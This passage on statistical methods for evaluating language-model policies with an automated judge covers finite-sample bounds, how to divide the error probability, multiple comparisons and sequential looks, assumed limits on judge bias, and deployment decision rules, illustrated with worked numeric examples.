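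### Inequalities for the mean residual

Some bounds are valid at any sample size if the labels are independent and the residuals have a known range. Suppose the residual Y − S lies between −1 and 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.25, as with a binary judge that wrongly passes about 3% of responses and wrongly fails another 3%. The evaluator wants a one-sided 95% lower bound on the mean residual that is only 0.05 below the estimate.

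Let R be the range, h the desired distance of 0.05 and δ the permitted error probability of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality requires

m = R² ln(1/δ)/(2h²)

gold labels. Bernstein's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ and gives

h = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/m) + R ln(1/δ)/(3m).

| Method | What it requires | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | An approximately normal mean | 68 |
| Betting, with the best fixed stake | A known range | about 180 |
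| Bernstein | A known range and variance | about 223 |
| Empirical Bernstein | A known range | about 706 |
| Hoeffding | A known range | about 2,397 |
| Hoeffding, weights up to 10 | A known range of weighted residuals | about 240,000 |

The empirical Bernstein count assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance. It is three times the ordinary Bernstein count because the inequality must also allow for error in the estimated variance.

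Under Hoeffding's inequality, even an excellent judge gives no benefit. A residual can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a gold label, so the inequality requires four times as many labels with the judge as without it (2,397 instead of 600). Bernstein's inequality accounts for how rarely the judge is wrong, and requires 223 labels with the judge, over 60% fewer than the 600. The normal approximation would suggest a 75% reduction, from 271 labels to 68.

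Weights of up to 10 widen the range of the weighted residuals to 20, which multiplies the number of labels required by Hoeffding's inequality by 100. The number required by Bernstein's inequality rises much less. The weights average 1 and never exceed 10, so their mean square is at most 10. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to the weights, the variance therefore increases at most tenfold, and about 2,225 labels are enough. But the evaluator must know this variance, which is hard to estimate when a few weights are large.

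Kuzborskij and colleagues argue that standard inequalities of this kind are poorly suited to heavy-tailed weights. To bound the self-normalised estimator, they simulate new sets of weights for the same prompts and measure how much the estimate could change. This does not require knowing how rewards arise. If the two policies choose entirely different actions, the measure does not shrink as the log grows, and the bound is uninformative.

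Betting-based intervals need no variance estimate and can still be narrow. To test whether the mean residual could be as low as c, the evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the residuals, Y − S, will be higher. Before seeing each gold label, the evaluator chooses a bet size λ small enough that wealth can never become negative. The label then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(Y − S − c).

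If the true mean is c or lower, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so wealth is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject c if wealth reaches 20, and the lower bound is the smallest value not rejected. In the worked example, the best fixed bet against a mean of −0.05 typically reaches 20 after about 180 labels. The evaluator needs somewhat more because it has to learn a good bet from the earlier labels.

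### Dividing the error probability

The lower bound on the policy's value is the sum of a lower bound on the mean judge score and a lower bound on the mean residual. If their error probabilities are δ₁ and δ₂, the chance that at least one fails is at most δ₁ + δ₂, even if the two estimates are correlated. The evaluator therefore chooses δ₁ and δ₂ so that they add up to 0.05.

Judge scores are plentiful, so the judge's average should get only a small part of the error probability. In the running example, with 10,000 judge scores and 400 gold labels, splitting an error probability of 0.05 equally between the judge's average and the residual gives a Hoeffding lower bound 0.149 below the estimate. Giving 0.005 to the judge's average and 0.045 to the residual reduces this distance to 0.141.

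The judge's average also takes up part of the permitted width. With the same uneven split, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 0.016 for the average of 10,000 judge scores. Keeping the total distance at 0.05 in the worked example leaves 0.034 for the residual, which raises the number of gold labels Bernstein's inequality requires from 223 to 456. With 100,000 judge scores, that number is 278. A finite-sample bound can therefore justify collecting many more judge scores than the normal planning formula would.

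### Many policies and repeated looks

A developer who tests 20 policies that only just fail a standard has a 64% chance of passing at least one if the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate. Dividing each test's error rate by the number of policies keeps the chance of any error to at most 5%, whether or not the policies share a log. The developer can then pick the policy with the highest lower bound, because all 20 bounds hold at once with at least 95% probability.

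For 20 policies, each bound gets an error probability of 0.0025. This doubles ln(1/δ), so the Hoeffding and Bernstein counts also double, to about 4,793 and 445 labels per policy. The normal count almost triples, from 68 to 197. The increase per policy is therefore fairly modest, although the total still grows with the number of policies that need their own labels.

This correction can't fix intervals that are already too narrow. In another demonstration, Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets, which gives 28 pairs. With 20 tickets, at least one bootstrap interval failed to contain the true difference about 90% of the time, even after an adjustment for the 28 comparisons. With intervals designed for small binary samples, this happened only 0.6% of the time. These intervals were too wide to rule out the worst prompt in 97% of samples of 20 tickets, but they ruled it out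 in 97% of samples of 80.

Checking the results repeatedly as labels arrive also raises the chance of a false positive. An ordinary two-sided 5% test applied at five equally spaced points gives a false positive about 14% of the time. If the evaluator plans five looks, each can use an error probability of 0.01. If the number of looks is unlimited, look number k can use an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these values add up to 0.05. Looking only each time the sample doubles keeps the number of looks small.

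Kuzborskij and colleagues use this technique in their simulation. They check whether it is precise enough after 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, and add up the error probabilities of all the checks. A simulation that stops after 1,024 rounds has 32 chances of error instead of two. Betting needs no such adjustment because Ville's inequality covers every time the evaluator might stop.

### Intervals from an assumed limit on judge error

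If an evaluator has no gold labels but assumes the judge's bias is at most B in either direction, the interval is the usual one for the mean judge score, widened by B on each side. With 10,000 fresh responses in the running example, the usual interval is 0.68 ± 0.009.

| Assumed limit on the bias | Interval for the policy's value | Contains 0.52? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 to 0.689 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.621 to 0.739 | No |
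| 0.10 | 0.571 to 0.789 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.471 to 0.889 | Yes |

The evaluator can also assume limits on the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge passes between 75% and 85% of good responses and between 40% and 60% of bad ones. Trying every combination in the Rogan–Gladen formula gives values from 0.32 to 0.80, and sampling error widens this to 0.28 to 0.83. The interval contains the true value, but it is too wide to compare the two policies.

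Limits taken from the log would look more useful but fail for the target policy. In the log, the judge passes 83% of good responses and 33% of bad ones, so an evaluator might assume ranges of 78% to 88% and 25% to 40%. The resulting interval, 0.56 to 0.83, excludes 0.52 because the judge passes 54% of the target policy's bad responses, which is above the assumed range.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same relation into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a permitted level α. If the judge has sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, a model exactly at the limit has a judged failure rate of

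α′ = (1 − q₁)(1 − α) + q₀α.

The test certifies the model if its judged failure rate is clearly below α′. With assumed limits on q₁ and q₀, the evaluator uses the pair of values that makes α′ smallest. For the first set of limits above, these are q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.40, so α′ = 0.15 + 0.25α. The judge fails 32% of the target policy's responses, with a one-sided upper limit of 32.8%, so the evaluator can certify only that fewer than about 71% are bad.

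Feng and colleagues usually estimate q₁ and q₀ from a small human-labelled sample, then lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty in both rates and in the judged failure rate. They claim finite-sample control of wrongful certification, but their theorem allows the error probability to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks to zero only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future remedy.

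Rare failures also make the test sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. Suppose we assume a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. It would then flag 5.85% of responses from a model with a 1% failure rate, and 5% from a model that never fails. If the judge actually flags only 4.15% of harmless responses, it would flag about 5% of responses from the model with the 1% failure rate, and that model would appear never to fail.

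The paper's experiments covered toxic-comment and hate-speech classifiers and the safety of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. With a good judge, the noisy test certified safe models more often than a test on the human labels alone. PPI-based tests usually did better than the noisy test, but none matched a hypothetical test that uses the judge's exact error rates, a shortfall Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap". They also derive a condition for the noisy test to beat human labels alone. In the running example, with a permitted failure rate of 50%, the square of the judge's Youden's index would have to exceed 0.82, but it is 0.07.

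*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses gold labels to set limits on the judge's two error rates, so its method does not work without them. The limits for each rate are a 75% credible interval (a range that contains the rate with 75% probability, given the labels and a prior), which adds some bias but reduces variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, and up to about 30% lower with separate limits for responses on which the judge was more or less confident.

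A lower mean squared error is useful for a point estimate, but it does not give a valid bound. If two independent intervals each have a 75% chance of containing their true rate, both do so only about 56% of the time. A 95% bound based on estimated limits needs wider intervals, and their chances of missing the true rates count towards the total error probability of 5%.

### What a deployment rule requires

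If a developer deploys a policy only when the lower bound on its value exceeds a required minimum, a valid 95% bound limits the chance of deploying a policy below that minimum to 5%. To keep this guarantee, the developer has to fix the minimum, the judge and its prompt, the list of policies and the schedule for checking the results before seeing the gold labels. The gold sample must be a random sample of the target policy's own responses, or a sample from a log with known weights and labelling probabilities.

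The policy's value also has to exceed the minimum by a clear margin. In the worked example, a policy that exceeds it by exactly 0.05 passes only about half the time with the label counts in the table. For an 80% chance of passing, the normal approximation needs 155 labels instead of 68, and Bernstein's inequality needs about 346 instead of 223. If the minimum is the current policy's value and the developer has only an estimate of it, part of the 5% error probability must also be set aside for an upper bound on that value.

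Without gold labels, the developer can report how large the judge's bias could be before the decision would change. In the running example, the one-sided lower bound on the target policy's mean judge score is 0.672, and the current policy's value is 0.58. Under the decision rule, the developer therefore deploys the target policy if they assume that the judge overrates it by less than 0.092. This assumption is false, because the judge overrates the target policy by 0.16, but it would look safe from the judge's bias on the log, which is 0.04.
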